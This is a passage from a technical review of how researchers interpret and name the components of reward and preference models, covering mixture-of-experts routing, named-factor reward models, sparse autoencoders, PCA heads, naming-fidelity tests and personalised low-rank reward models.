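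Changing the router's weights can reverse a choice only if at least two experts rank the answers differently. The large gains therefore show that the sparse experts do much more than sort prompts by topic. They rank answers differently, and these differences are useful beyond the training data.

The comparison between sparse MoE and the conventional mixture is weaker evidence that any expert corresponds to a preference people can name. Uncorrelated experts offer more rankings to choose from, whether or not each ranking has a meaning. Sparse MoE also has more coherent routing, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of interpretable experts from the benefit of different ones. One ablation run could provide a better test because its experts have a correlation of 0.01 but a purity of only 55%. Wang and colleagues report no adaptation results for that run.

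They report which expert gained the most weight for each of three attributes and describe the matches as plausible. For factual accuracy, it was the expert for summarising or extracting information from a text, which makes some sense. For innovativeness, it was the expert for questions with a factual error or an absurd premise, a much looser connection.

The size of the advantage depends on the training data. The table gives average accuracy on the seven attributes before and after adaptation.

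| Base model and training data | Conventional mixture | Sparse MoE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, preference-700K | 43.9% → 53.5% | 46.3% → 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, preference-700K | 44.4% → 65.9% | 44.1% → 80.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, LMArena | 62.3% → 78.7% | 57.4% → 79.2% |

With LMArena data, sparse MoE still gained more but finished only half a point ahead, because it started almost five points behind. An ensemble of 20 reward models, reweighted without a router, scored slightly higher than either, at 80.0%. For five simulated users in another dataset, sparse MoE rose from 91.6% to 94.1%, while an unadapted single-head model scored 92.4%.

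### Replications and other work on experts

The closest thing to a replication comes from largely the same researchers. In *Beyond Routing Weights*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) retrained sparse MoE with five random seeds. On preference-700K, experts beat the others by an average of 17.8 points on their highest-weighted prompts, in line with the earlier result. On the Reddit data from the four-category experiment, the advantage with 20 experts was only 0.07 points. In separate runs, it was 5.1 points with five experts, 2.8 with ten, and 2.5 with 20 experts on a different base model.

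This qualifies the claim that the objective decides whether experts separate. The loss had the same three terms in all these runs, so the number of experts, the data and the base model also matter. The Reddit experts were no harder to describe than the preference-700K experts. Their description fidelity was 0.34, compared with 0.26, although the two studies calculated it slightly differently. So an expert can have a recognisable theme without having an advantage on the prompts that fit it.

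The same study tries to describe how experts judge answers. For each pair, it measures an expert's contribution as

c_k = π_k(x) · | r_k(x, preferred) − r_k(x, rejected) |

An expert's contribution is large only when the router uses the expert and the expert clearly separates the two answers. Wang and colleagues apply the three terms to these contributions instead of the routing weights, then have a language model describe the pairs with the largest values. The descriptions often name preferences, such as one for "blunt, sardonic humor rather than polite, measured replies" or one for correcting a false premise instead of accepting it.

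But these experts overlap more. On preference-700K, three of the 20 received the same description, about exact adherence to a required output format. An expert was 94.4% accurate on its own top pairs, but the others averaged only 1.7 points less on those pairs. On this dataset, terms based on routing produced distinct experts named after topics, while terms based on contributions produced experts that differed little, several of which had preference-like names. Wang and colleagues caution that their results are not "proof of ground truth disentanglement".

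Research on language models with experts inside their layers also supports part of the diagnosis, although the comparison is indirect because these experts process text instead of scoring answers. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) concludes that, without an explicit objective, there is no reason to expect the inputs a router treats as similar to be ones that humans would consider similar. *RouterInterp* (2026) argues that a routing decision can have several unrelated causes even if the expert itself represents its features cleanly. If so, a single label for everything routed to an expert could mislead.

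Other preference models also use experts that are meant to specialise. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) gives DPO several expert policies with weights that depend on the input, and *PrefMoE* (2026) uses experts to score sequences of states and actions. Both are designed for data that mix different preferences, so they raise the same question of what each expert has learned.

### The missing terms in Latent Preference Coding

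LPC's objective has no term for sparsity, balance or diversity. Its KL term is not a substitute, because the prior and posterior networks can satisfy it while both spread weight over many similar codes. The pressure on individual codes may be even weaker than in a conventional mixture of experts, where the loss includes a separate prediction from each expert, because LPC makes one prediction from the blend. If Wang and colleagues' account is right, we should therefore expect entangled codes by default.

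This is an extrapolation, because LPC trains a whole language model instead of small heads on a frozen one. Training LPC with and without the three terms would test it. The sparsity and balance terms apply directly to the code weights. The diversity term requires computing the reward gap under each code alone, but only the output layer would have to run once per code, because LPC adds its latent vector just before that layer.

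## The case for starting from factors people can name

In sparse mixtures of experts, researchers name the components only after training, and most of the names describe kinds of prompt. Other researchers start with readable factors, such as honesty or brevity, attach a score or a direction to each one, and then measure how well these predict people's choices. This partly settles the meaning of each component in advance, but leaves open whether the component measures the quality it is named after and whether the list includes the factors that decide choices. Researchers who take this approach differ in how much they fix before looking at the data.

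### Factors chosen in advance

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, fix the most in advance. Their reward model, ArmoRM, has 19 scores, each named after a quality that annotators had already rated in one of eight datasets, such as helpfulness, correctness or verbosity. Each score is a linear function of a frozen reward model's last hidden state, fitted to the ratings by least squares. As in a mixture of experts, a router sets each score's weight from the prompt, but here the scores have names before the router is trained. The final reward is the weighted sum of the scores.

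Ratings also carry more information than preference pairs, because answers rated 1 and 5 produce the same pair as answers rated 2 and 3.

On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, ArmoRM scored 89.0, against 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model from which it took its frozen layers. It gained most on reasoning (from 86.4% to 97.3%) and difficult chat questions (from 65.1% to 76.8%), and lost 2.5 points on ordinary chat. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of named factors, because ArmoRM also learned from graded ratings, while the Bradley-Terry model learned only from preference pairs.

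The names turned out to be less reliable than the annotation forms suggest. Most of the scores correlated strongly with verbosity, so a score called "honesty" could partly measure length. ArmoRM therefore uses corrected scores:

r_i' = r_i − λ_i · r_verbosity

λ_i is set so that the corrected score has no correlation with verbosity across UltraFeedback. If the honesty score rose by about 0.5 for each extra point of verbosity, λ would be about 0.5, and an answer with 4 for honesty and 2 for verbosity would get a corrected score of 3. Because the correction holds only on average over one dataset, the corrected honesty score could still depend on verbosity for some kinds of prompts, such as mathematics. It could also depend on something else that often accompanies honesty, such as a formal tone.

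Naming a model's outputs doesn't guarantee that it computes them in an orderly way. *reward-lens* (2026) measures the point in a network at which the gap between two answers' scores reaches half its final size. In a single-score model, this point was about 90% of the way through for every quality tested. In ArmoRM, which has named outputs, it came earlier on average and varied much more from one pair of answers to the next.

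Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, also start from a fixed list, but apply it to existing reward models. They train probes (small classifiers) to read six qualities from a frozen model's last hidden state: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. On the easier version of their benchmark, which has two labels per quality, average accuracy was 79.6% for the best 8-billion-parameter reward model and 75.2% for a baseline built on the same chat model. No reward model ranked near the top on all six qualities.

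A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains information about a quality, but not that the reward depends on it. Researchers check even the first conclusion with control tasks, which measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Probes on five reward models of different sizes all scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, as they would if each had given the more common label almost every time.

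Huo and colleagues estimate which qualities matter for a particular answer by grouping example answers by label and measuring the straight-line distance from that answer's hidden state to the centre of each group. They interpret a short distance as a sign that the reward relies on that quality. A prompt asking how to make a pipe bomb, for example, lies close to the harmlessness centres. But those centres come from a safety dataset, while the centres for the other five qualities all come from a different one, so a prompt about bombs would probably lie near the safety data whether or not the reward relied on harmlessness.

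The distances are useful even if this interpretation is wrong. Huo and colleagues trained a language model by reinforcement learning and ignored the reward for any answer far from every centre. The model's win rate was 62.5%, compared with 57.3% when they used all the rewards and 54.3% when they discarded the same number at random. Rewards for unfamiliar answers seem less trustworthy.

### Names proposed by a language model

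Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, let a language model write the list. Their procedure needs descriptions of the options but no human choices:

1. The language model reads pairs of options and writes reasons for choosing each one.
2. It condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions, each with a name and a description of its two ends.
3. It compares many pairs of options on each dimension, and a Bradley-Terry fit turns these comparisons into a score for every option.
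4. A regression finds the direction in an embedding space (a space in which each text is a vector) that best reproduces the scores.

The researchers therefore named each dimension first, then fit a direction to that name. For chatbot answers, the dimensions included conciseness, structure, clarity and emotional resonance.

Chatbot answers were also the hardest of the four domains Wojtowicz and colleagues tried. Fifteen dimensions captured 6.2% of the variance in the differences between answers, while ten dimensions captured 15.1% for moral dilemmas. Much of the variation between two texts has no bearing on which one people prefer, so the low figure isn't necessarily a failure. The overlap between dimensions is a greater concern. They measure independence as the share of variation along one dimension that the others cannot predict. This share averaged 0.88 for moral dilemmas but only 0.54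 for chatbot answers. They calculate it after making the directions orthogonal, so the original named directions may overlap more.

They then ran experiments on moral dilemmas and films, with about 450 people in each. Each person made 20 choices, and a preference model predicted each choice from the others. The model was 8.1 points more accurate on dilemmas and 6.8 points more accurate on films when restricted to the ten named dimensions than when restricted to ten random directions.

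This supports the list as a whole more than the individual names. As with Eldagla and colleagues' reward directions, the ten directions can be mixed into ten others that make the same predictions. If the mixing is a rotation, the penalty on the person's weights also stays the same, because it depends only on the overall length of the weight vector. Ten rotated directions, each mixing several named factors, would therefore have given the same 8.1 points. Ten unnamed principal components also did about as well as the named dimensions on films, though not on dilemmas.

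### Names given to patterns in the data

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) learn factors from pairs of answers instead of choosing them in advance. They convert both answers in a pair to embeddings, subtract one from the other, and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This network rebuilds each difference from a few entries in a learned dictionary. Their dictionaries have 32 entries, called features, and about four are active on a typical pair. GPT-5 reads five pairs on which a feature is strongly active and describes what distinguishes the two answers. The researchers then use logistic regression to estimate how much the feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

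Since both answers respond to the same prompt, the names describe answers instead of prompts. On LMArena, where users vote between chatbots, refusing a request lowers an answer's win rate by 31 points, and Markdown formatting raises it by 19. Across datasets, the features predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a fine-tuned reward model. (AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, and guessing gives 0.5.)

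The refusal feature also proved useful in practice. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs with the largest values of this feature and trained a reward model on the modified data. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%.

An accurate name for a factor can still mislead people about the preference behind it. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasising environmental sustainability lowers an answer's win rate by 34 points, probably because sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts, as the examples suggest. Someone who saw only the name and the win rate could conclude that the annotators were hostile to environmentalism, but 75% of them described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, which makes that less likely.

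Other researchers apply sparse autoencoders to the hidden states of language models and reward models. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), GPT-4o names features from the texts that activate them. One feature covers calculations, programming and mathematical reasoning, which is again a kind of content. *SparseRM* (2025) takes feature names from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue. Of the ten features most relevant to preferences on TruthfulQA, only four have names directly related to judging whether a statement is correct.

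The simplest way to find patterns is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the orthogonal directions along which data vary most. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, apply it to 550,000 differences between the hidden states of preferred and rejected answers, and use each component as a separate scoring head. To name the heads, they test the first 100 on pairs labelled by attribute and find the most accurate head for each attribute. With a 2-billion-parameter reward model, head 9 was right on 96.4% of the humour pairs, compared with 69.0% for an ordinary single-head model. Head 9 also tied for the best score on user-friendliness, and head 12 was best on both storytelling and creative language, so the same head can be given more than one name.

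Luo and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect components to match preferences. They argue that fitting a reward direction w leads approximately to an eigenvector of Σ, the covariance matrix of the differences z, as PCA does. The argument assumes that the differences average to zero and that the scores w·z are small. Under those assumptions, however, the Bradley-Terry objective is

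E[log sigmoid(w·z)] ≈ −log 2 − (1/8) wᵀΣw

For a w of fixed length, this is highest along the direction with the least variance, while PCA ranks the direction with the most variance first. Centring the data also removes the average difference between preferred and rejected answers, which is the simplest evidence of what people prefer. Luo and colleagues call the connection approximate, but the algebra gives no reason to expect high-variance directions to be preferences, so the case for these heads depends on the experiments.

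In their survey, Sun and van der Schaar describe the heads as highly interpretable. But Luo and colleagues did not examine each head to identify its attribute, and they warn that their method does not control what a head means.

### Testing a name on new examples

A name based on a feature's strongest examples will usually fit those examples, so a fair test needs new ones. Movva and colleagues give a language model only the name and an unseen pair of answers, and ask which answer has more of the named quality. The name's fidelity is the correlation between these judgements and the feature's activity over 300 pairs, much like the description fidelity used for experts. A name passes if the correlation is statistically significant after a correction for testing 32 features.

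On average, 19.6 of the 32 names passed. The standard is fairly lenient. With 300 pairs, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, and at that level the name accounts for only 3% of the variation in the feature's activity. The mean fidelity was 0.33. Each name was also the best of five candidates by the same measure, which probably inflates the figure a little.

Names for principal components did much worse on the same test. Only 4.9 of 32 passed, with a mean fidelity of 0.13. Even names for the 32 embedding coordinates with the highest variance did better, with 12.7 passing. Movva and colleagues used different representations from Luo and colleagues, so this result doesn't directly refute the names given to Luo's heads. But it fits the results on films, where principal components predicted choices well without any names.

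In another test, three machine-learning researchers rated the names of 47 features from Movva and colleagues. By the median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful. But the researchers judged whether a name was clear and informative, not whether it matched the feature's behaviour, so a clear but wrong name could have passed.

Wojtowicz and colleagues found that people's approval can increase without a significant gain in predictive accuracy. In one condition, participants could keep or remove the preferences that the model inferred from their choices. This feedback improved accuracy by 4.5 points on dilemmas but made no significant difference on films (−0.7 points). Even on films, participants clearly preferred the summaries of their tastes that included their feedback.

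Comparing the features with annotators' own reasons is a more demanding test. Movva and colleagues took 5,000 pairs for which annotators had explained their choice, and used a language model to check whether each explanation matched any of the pair's four active features. At least one feature matched for 60.4% of the pairs, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. If the four matches were independent, the match rate would be about 21% per active feature and 10% per inactive one. The features therefore carry some information about the reasons. But active features and typical explanations both describe differences between the answers, so some of the extra matches would occur even if the features had not influenced the choice.

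An intruder test can be run without naming a component. People see four examples on which the component is strongly active and one on which it is not, and try to pick the odd one out. Guessing is correct 20% of the time, so 16 correct answers out of 50 would be significant at the 5% level. The idea comes from research on topic models, where people look for the word that doesn't belong in a group.

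For preference codes, the intruder has to match the other examples in topic. If four examples are about cooking and the fifth is about tax law, people will find the intruder even if the code has nothing to do with preferences. A fairer test would use five pairs of answers to cooking questions, where the code predicts a strong preference for one answer in four of the pairs and no preference in the fifth.

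### Names for random components

A name can also pass these tests when the component has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers. A language model named the features and then used each name to predict where its feature was active. In "detection", it picked out the texts that activate the feature. In "fuzzing", it judged whether the highlighted words in a text were the ones that activated the feature.

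In many settings, names for the random networks scored about as well as names for the trained ones, though the gap was clearer in the smaller models. The test could detect failure, because scores fell to near chance when Heap and colleagues replaced the trained model's input vectors with fresh noise for every word.

The names given to features in random networks may have been accurate. Those features tended to respond to one or a few words, which makes them easy to describe and predict. In the trained networks, features in later layers were less tied to particular words. A high score therefore shows that a name describes some pattern in the text, but that pattern may have nothing to do with what the network learned.

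The same caution applies to names for preferences. Movva and colleagues' autoencoder never uses the annotators' choices, so shuffling those choices at random would remove the regression's effects but leave every feature, name and fidelity score unchanged. This means that fidelity is evidence about how the answers differ, and only the regression is evidence about preferences. A suitable baseline for LPC would be to name the codes twice, once using weights from the trained prior network and once using weights from an untrained one.

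Luo and colleagues used a different kind of random baseline, comparing 100 principal components with 100 random heads. They used five labelled pairs per attribute to set each head's weight. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on RPR, the dataset of pairs labelled by attribute.

| Source of the hidden states | Single trained head | Random heads (uniform) | Random heads (Gaussian) | Principal components |
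|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B reward model | 71.4 | 84.8 | 77.1 | 90.0 |
| Llama3-8B reward model | 84.4 | 82.3 | 87.5 | 93.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B chat model | 74.6 | 63.0 | not given | 79.6 |

Principal components did best in every row. With the Gemma-2B reward model, they gained 18.6 points over a single head, but the better set of random heads gained 13.4. Much of the benefit there came from having many different heads to choose from. With the chat model, random heads did worse than the single head, so their success depends on the hidden states.

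This baseline tests adaptation, not whether the heads match the attributes they are named after. Testing that would require finding the best of 100 random heads for each attribute, but Luo and colleagues compare their best heads only with a single trained head. If 100 heads guessed independently on 84 pairs, the best would get about 64% right, far below the 96.4% on humour, so selecting the luckiest of many guessing heads cannot explain the strongest results. But random heads on a reward model's hidden states can do much better than guessing, so 64% is too low a threshold.

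### Factors missing from the list

Fixed lists can miss factors that nobody thought of. Huo and colleagues found answers that lay far from the centres for all six of their qualities, and concluded that the reward for these answers may depend on something outside the list. A list written by a language model can be broader, but Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that it may inherit the model's biases. Such a list contains reasons that sound plausible, so it may miss real influences on choices that sound implausible.

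Movva and colleagues argue that this is why the search should start from the data. They compared their method with *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025), which also starts from the data but has a language model read individual pairs and propose written principles. They took the top ten factors from each method on each of five datasets. Of their own 50 factors, 43 significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles tended to be broader, and they missed LMArena users' preferences for unsafe answers and for Markdown. When a single regression included both sets, 34 of Movva and colleagues' factors and 21 of the principles remained significant, so each method captured something the other missed.

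Starting from the data can also miss factors, because it can reveal a factor only if the answers differ in it. Movva and colleagues call such a factor a measurable preference. The PRISM dataset uses answers from 21 language models, and its features mostly concern style, tone and refusals. Community Alignment uses one model prompted to express diverse values, and its features concern content, such as practical steps or social justice. A learned codebook may therefore lack a code for a factor because the answers in its training data hardly varied in it.

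Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to encode correctness. Their method therefore provides little evidence about accuracy, which is one of the first factors anyone would look for in LPC's codes. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, their features reached an AUC of only 0.587, compared with 0.789 for a reward model, so they achieved about 30% of the reward model's advantage over guessing.

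Named factors could still be used to test learned codes. Each LPC code defines its own reward gap between two answers, so one could check whether any code's gaps closely follow differences in a named quality. A first attempt could use UltraFeedback's separate ratings, which would require no new annotation. If a code closely matched one rating and only weakly matched the others, that would support naming the code after that rating. A code that matched none of them would be harder to interpret, since it could represent a mixture of several factors or a single factor missing from the list.

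## The case that separate directions may not be recoverable

Checking codes against named qualities assumes that the training data contain several distinct preferences and that a model can separate them, but neither is guaranteed. Eldagla and colleagues used a method designed to find differences between people instead of between prompts. They found one direction that helps predict everyone's choices, but no measurable benefit from adding a separate direction for each person.

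### Splitting each user's weights

Their method builds on low-rank reward modelling, which Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, proposed as a cheap way to fit a reward model to each user. A frozen reward model turns a prompt x and an answer y into a vector e(x, y), which has 4,096 entries in these experiments. All users share K directions in that space, the columns of a matrix V, and each user u has K weights, w_u:

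r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u

"Low-rank" means assuming that a few shared directions are enough to describe everyone's preferences. With K = 8, fitting a new user means learning 8 numbers instead of 4,096. LoRe's weights are non-negative and sum to one, like LPC's mixture weights, but they belong to a person instead of a prompt.

Eldagla and colleagues' version, Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), splits each user's weights into w_u = w̄ + δ_u, where w̄ is the same for everyone and δ_u is the user's personal deviation. It also allows negative weights. Suppose the first direction rewards detail and the second rewards caution. If w̄ is (1.0, 0.5) and a user's δ_u is (−1.4, 0.1), that user's weights are (−0.4, 0.6), so the user dislikes the detail that most people like. LoRe could represent this user only if another of its directions penalised detail.

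Training minimises

−mean log sigmoid(Δᵀ V(w̄ + δ_u)) + λ_pop ‖V w̄‖² + λ_δ · mean ‖V δ_u‖²

where Δ is the preferred answer's vector minus the rejected answer's. The last two terms keep the shared and personal parts small unless they improve predictions. Because one can mix the columns of V without changing any prediction, Eldagla and colleagues interpret only the combined directions: V w̄, the population direction, and V(w̄ + δ_u), the direction for one user. Setting every δ_u to zero after training then measures how much the personal parts contribute.

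### No measurable gain from the personal parts

Eldagla and colleagues applied RBD to two datasets that record who made each choice. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,500 people from 75 countries, who were recruited to talk to language models about topics of their own choosing, many of them controversial. Community Alignment, released in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in five countries. Eldagla and colleagues used data from 1,029 people in PRISM and 200 in Community Alignment. Those 200 each had at least 50 usable pairs in English, with a median of 225.

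On Community Alignment, RBD predicted held-out choices about 3 percentage points more accurately than the frozen reward model, which was right 64.0% of the time. Setting the personal parts to zero lowered accuracy by 0.07 percentage points, with a spread of 0.19 points across runs. A second test, on both datasets, compared predictions of each user's choices using that user's own direction with predictions using a randomly chosen other user's direction. The difference was about 0.00.

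The spread of 0.0019 doesn't include the uncertainty from testing on a limited number of pairs. If removing the personal parts changed the prediction on 5% of the 9,010 held-out pairs, the 95% interval would extend about half a point either side of the estimate. An average gain of a full point would then be very unlikely. But a personal direction that added 8 points for one user in twenty would raise the average by only 0.4 points, which this test could miss.

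The penalty on δ_u could also have suppressed real differences. Eldagla and colleagues tried nine penalty strengths, including zero, and found no gain at any of them. They also found none among the 141 users with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least 250, so a simple shortage of data per person doesn't explain the Community Alignment result. Training stopped once the validation score levelled off, which may still have kept the personal parts small.

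Another experiment fitted the shared parts on 140 users, then froze them and learned only δ_u for 60 new users. The table gives accuracy on the new users' held-out pairs.

| Pairs from each new user | Population direction alone | With a personal part | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 |

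Adapting to the person never helped, and with few pairs it probably hurt by fitting noise. The population direction alone beat the frozen reward model by 2.9 points on people who were not in its training data.

On the same Community Alignment data, LoRe fitted 99.5% of the training choices but predicted only about 61% of the held-out ones, compared with 72.5% and 67% for RBD. Directions from a model that has memorised its training pairs describe only those pairs, so there is little point in naming the directions.

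### Planting preferences that the method should find

A null result could mean that the data contain no personal directions or that the method can't find them. Eldagla and colleagues tested the second possibility with two planted-factor controls.

For the first, they invented 60 users, each of whom likes some of ten concepts and dislikes others. A language model wrote 20 answers to each of 60 prompts, one for the high end and one for the low end of each concept, and all the users judged the same answers. If each user had judged a separate set, a single direction could have succeeded by detecting whom an answer was written for. Users disagreed about which answer was better in 37% of the distinct pairs.

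In one run, a single direction for everyone predicted 52.2% of choices, while each user's own direction predicted 91.1%. Averaged over four runs, a user's own direction beat another user's by 40 percentage points, compared with roughly zero on the real data. Identifying users was harder than predicting their choices, with only about half of the recovered directions closer to the right user's planted direction than to anyone else's.

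On the same data, LoRe predicted 50.9% of choices with one shared direction, while RBD predicted 89.0%. LoRe's weights are non-negative, so it needed a second direction to represent the opposite preference. With two directions, it predicted 88.8%. LPC's weights are also non-negative, so two of its codes could be opposite ends of one factor.

The second control used PRISM's own answers. Eldagla and colleagues chose a direction, removed each difference vector's component along it, and added a new component that pointed one way for half of the users and the opposite way for the rest. Held-out accuracy rose from 0.54 without the added signal to 0.83 with it. Personal directions then predicted 88% of choices, against 57% for a single direction. So about 15 pairs per user, roughly what PRISM provides, are enough to find a preference of this strength.

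However, the planted preference was very strong, with a length half that of the median difference vector. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a difference vector's component along a random direction is typically about 1/√4096, or 1/64, of its length, so the planted preference was about 32 times as large as a typical component. The only other strength reported was eight times greater, so the control doesn't show how weak a preference can be before RBD misses it.

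Both controls also put the preference directly into the vectors that RBD uses. The invented users' choices follow exactly from where the answers lie along the concept directions, and the researchers left out pairs on which a user was nearly indifferent. Real users' preferences may not follow a straight line in this space, or the frozen model may barely represent them. Eldagla and colleagues accept that they have not ruled out weaker or differently encoded preferences, and note that they tested only two datasets and one frozen model, the 8-billion-parameter reward model Skywork.

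### Named concepts that overlap

Eldagla and colleagues also tried to name the population direction, and ran into two problems that would affect anyone naming codes the same way. For each of eleven concepts, including helpfulness, safety and confidence, they used a language model to write pairs of answers that differed in that concept. They then calculated the concept vector by averaging the vectors on each side of the pairs and taking the difference.

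The first problem is that eleven names did not give eleven separate measurements. Effective rank estimates how many independent directions a set of vectors really covers:

effective rank = exp(−Σ_i p_i log p_i)

Here p_i is the share of the i-th singular value, which measures how far the vectors extend along the i-th of a set of perpendicular axes. Eleven perpendicular vectors of equal length have an effective rank of 11, and eleven copies of one vector have an effective rank of 1. Shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give about 2.2. The eleven concepts had an effective rank of 3.48, and the five that concern general quality had an effective rank of 1.54. The vectors for safety and values had a cosine similarity of 0.98, so a code that matched one would almost certainly match the other. For the synthetic users, the researchers replaced most of the quality concepts with stylistic ones, which raised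 the effective rank to 5.19 for twelve concepts.

Overlap can also come from the people or models that rate answers. In PRISM's opening survey, Kirk and colleagues found that people's importance ratings for factuality, fluency and helpfulness formed one cluster, and those for values, creativity and diversity formed another. The relevant measure for LPC is how closely GPT-4's ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness agree in UltraFeedback. The same calculation is possible for HelpSteer, which also has separate ratings for each quality.

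The correlation between helpfulness and truthfulness ratings limits what a model can learn from choices alone. If the differences between two answers' ratings are roughly normally distributed with correlation ρ, the two ratings rank the answers in opposite orders in a share arccos(ρ)/π of pairs. That share is 33% for a correlation of 0.5, 20% for 0.8 and 14% for 0.9. With LPC's roughly 62,000 training pairs, a correlation of 0.8 would leave about 12,700 in which the more helpful answer is the less truthful one. A model would have to learn the distinction mostly from those pairs, which aren't labelled as such. The concern is realistic, because ArmoRM's named scores overlapped enough to need a correction for verbosity.

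### Concept vectors that depend on who wrote the text

The second problem is that a concept vector depends on which language model wrote the contrasting answers. Eldagla and colleagues gave two models identical instructions for six concepts. Across the concepts, the two versions of the vector had an average cosine of 0.667, where 1 means the same direction. Creativity had the highest cosine, at 0.953. The two repetition vectors pointed in somewhat opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.248, although both sets of text looked correct on inspection. Without repetition, the average is 0.85.

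Random variation in the text doesn't explain this. When the researchers split one model's pairs in half and computed the vector from each half, the cosines between the two versions were between 0.85 and 0.99.

The disagreement is large compared with the match Eldagla and colleagues were trying to measure. The population direction matched confidence best, but with a cosine of only 0.077, so confidence accounts for less than 1% of the direction's squared length. Seven of the eleven concepts matched better than random directions typically would, but diversity no longer did when the second model had written the text. The researchers recommend reporting which model wrote the text or averaging over several models.

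A low cosine can exaggerate a disagreement, though. What matters for predictions is how closely two directions a and b agree in their scores on real pairs:

correlation of scores = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the difference vectors. If those vectors vary mostly along a few axes, two directions that agree on those axes can rank answers similarly even if they are nearly perpendicular overall. On Community Alignment, the population direction and the frozen model's own scoring vector had a cosine of 0.055, but their scores correlated at 0.75. Comparing the two versions of each concept by their scores would show how much the choice of writer matters in practice.

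### A formatting error that looked like success

While testing LoRe on PRISM, Eldagla and colleagues found an error in Bose and colleagues' released code. The code stored the preferred answer as plain text but the rejected answer as a Python list, with brackets and quotation marks around it, so a model could identify the preferred answer from the punctuation. Once both answers had the same format, held-out accuracy fell from about 0.98 to about 0.59, roughly the frozen reward model's level.

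The test set couldn't expose the mistake because its pairs had the same formatting. Every column of V had converged on the direction that encoded the punctuation. Such a direction would probably reappear every time the model was retrained and would predict choices almost perfectly, without representing anyone's preference.

The only response from Bose and colleagues that Eldagla and colleagues describe is private correspondence, which indicated that the error had affected the published accuracies. Bose and colleagues had reported 71.0% for LoRe on PRISM and 62.5% for a single reward shared by everyone. It is unclear how the error led to those figures, because neither is close to 98% and a single shared reward could have used the punctuation as easily as LoRe could.

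### Evidence that people do differ

One reply to the null result is that people plainly want different things. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the five countries (a separate group from the dataset's annotators) and asked them to choose between answers that reflected different values, such as traditional or secular views, or an emphasis on security or self-expression. Within every country, people's average choices varied widely.

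Some of that range would appear even if nobody had stable values. Each person saw 20 prompts. If the prompts were evenly divided, about seven would have concerned each of the two value scales. With answers scored 0, 0.5 or 1, the average of seven random answers would have a standard deviation of √((1/6)/7), or 0.15. One could separate stable values from chance by checking whether a person's choices on half of the prompts predict their choices on the other half.

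In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues found that people's preferences differed even when their prompts were effectively the same, such as "Does God exist?", which seven religious and seven irreligious people asked. But disagreement about one prompt doesn't imply a personal direction that holds across prompts. The importance people gave to each quality in the survey was only weakly correlated with the reasons they later gave for their choices, perhaps because what they wanted depended on the conversation.

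PRISM's answers may also have been too similar to reveal how people differ. Zhang and colleagues tested this by, in effect, planting another preference. They kept the answers but had GPT-4o choose whichever better reflected a given value, then trained models on those choices. The trained models did little better than chance at expressing the value, as judged by GPT-4o. When the candidate answers came from a model asked to write four responses with diverse values, the trained models won about 70–90% of comparisons with the original model. In a related test on everyday prompts, ordinary sampling produced at least one traditional answer in only 15% of sets of four, while asking for diverse values did so in 60%.

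This is a good explanation for the null result on PRISM, where even a consistent preference was hard to learn. It is a weaker explanation for Community Alignment, which used the diverse method to generate its answers. Eldagla and colleagues kept only English comparisons, about a third of that dataset, which probably reduced the cultural variety. But Zhang and colleagues found wide differences among Americans too, so the English filter alone seems unlikely to explain the result.

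### Gains from personalised reward models

Another reply is that personalised models often predict choices better than shared ones. Besides their PRISM results, Bose and colleagues reported two comparisons of LoRe with a single shared reward. On simulated users with very different tastes, LoRe was right 93.8% of the time and the shared reward 86.4%. On summaries of Reddit posts that 40 real annotators had judged, LoRe led by 5.6 percentage points with 100 training pairs per person and by 2.8 with 150.

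In *PAL*, Chen and colleagues also report gains: on Reddit summaries, their method's accuracy was 1.7% higher than the previous best method's for known users and 36% higher for new users. When Bose and colleagues ran PAL on their own version of the Reddit data, it beat a single reward by 4.9 points for new users with 100 training pairs per known user, but fell half a point behind with 150. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* reports that about ten responses are enough to infer a user's rewards, whereas ten pairs made RBD's predictions slightly worse.

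A personalised model could beat a single shared reward because of how it was trained, even if its personal weights contributed nothing. In one run on Community Alignment, RBD's population direction was right 70.5% of the time, while an ordinary single direction fitted to the same choices was right 64.9% of the time. Both make the same prediction for every user, so the 5.6-point gap must come from how they were trained.

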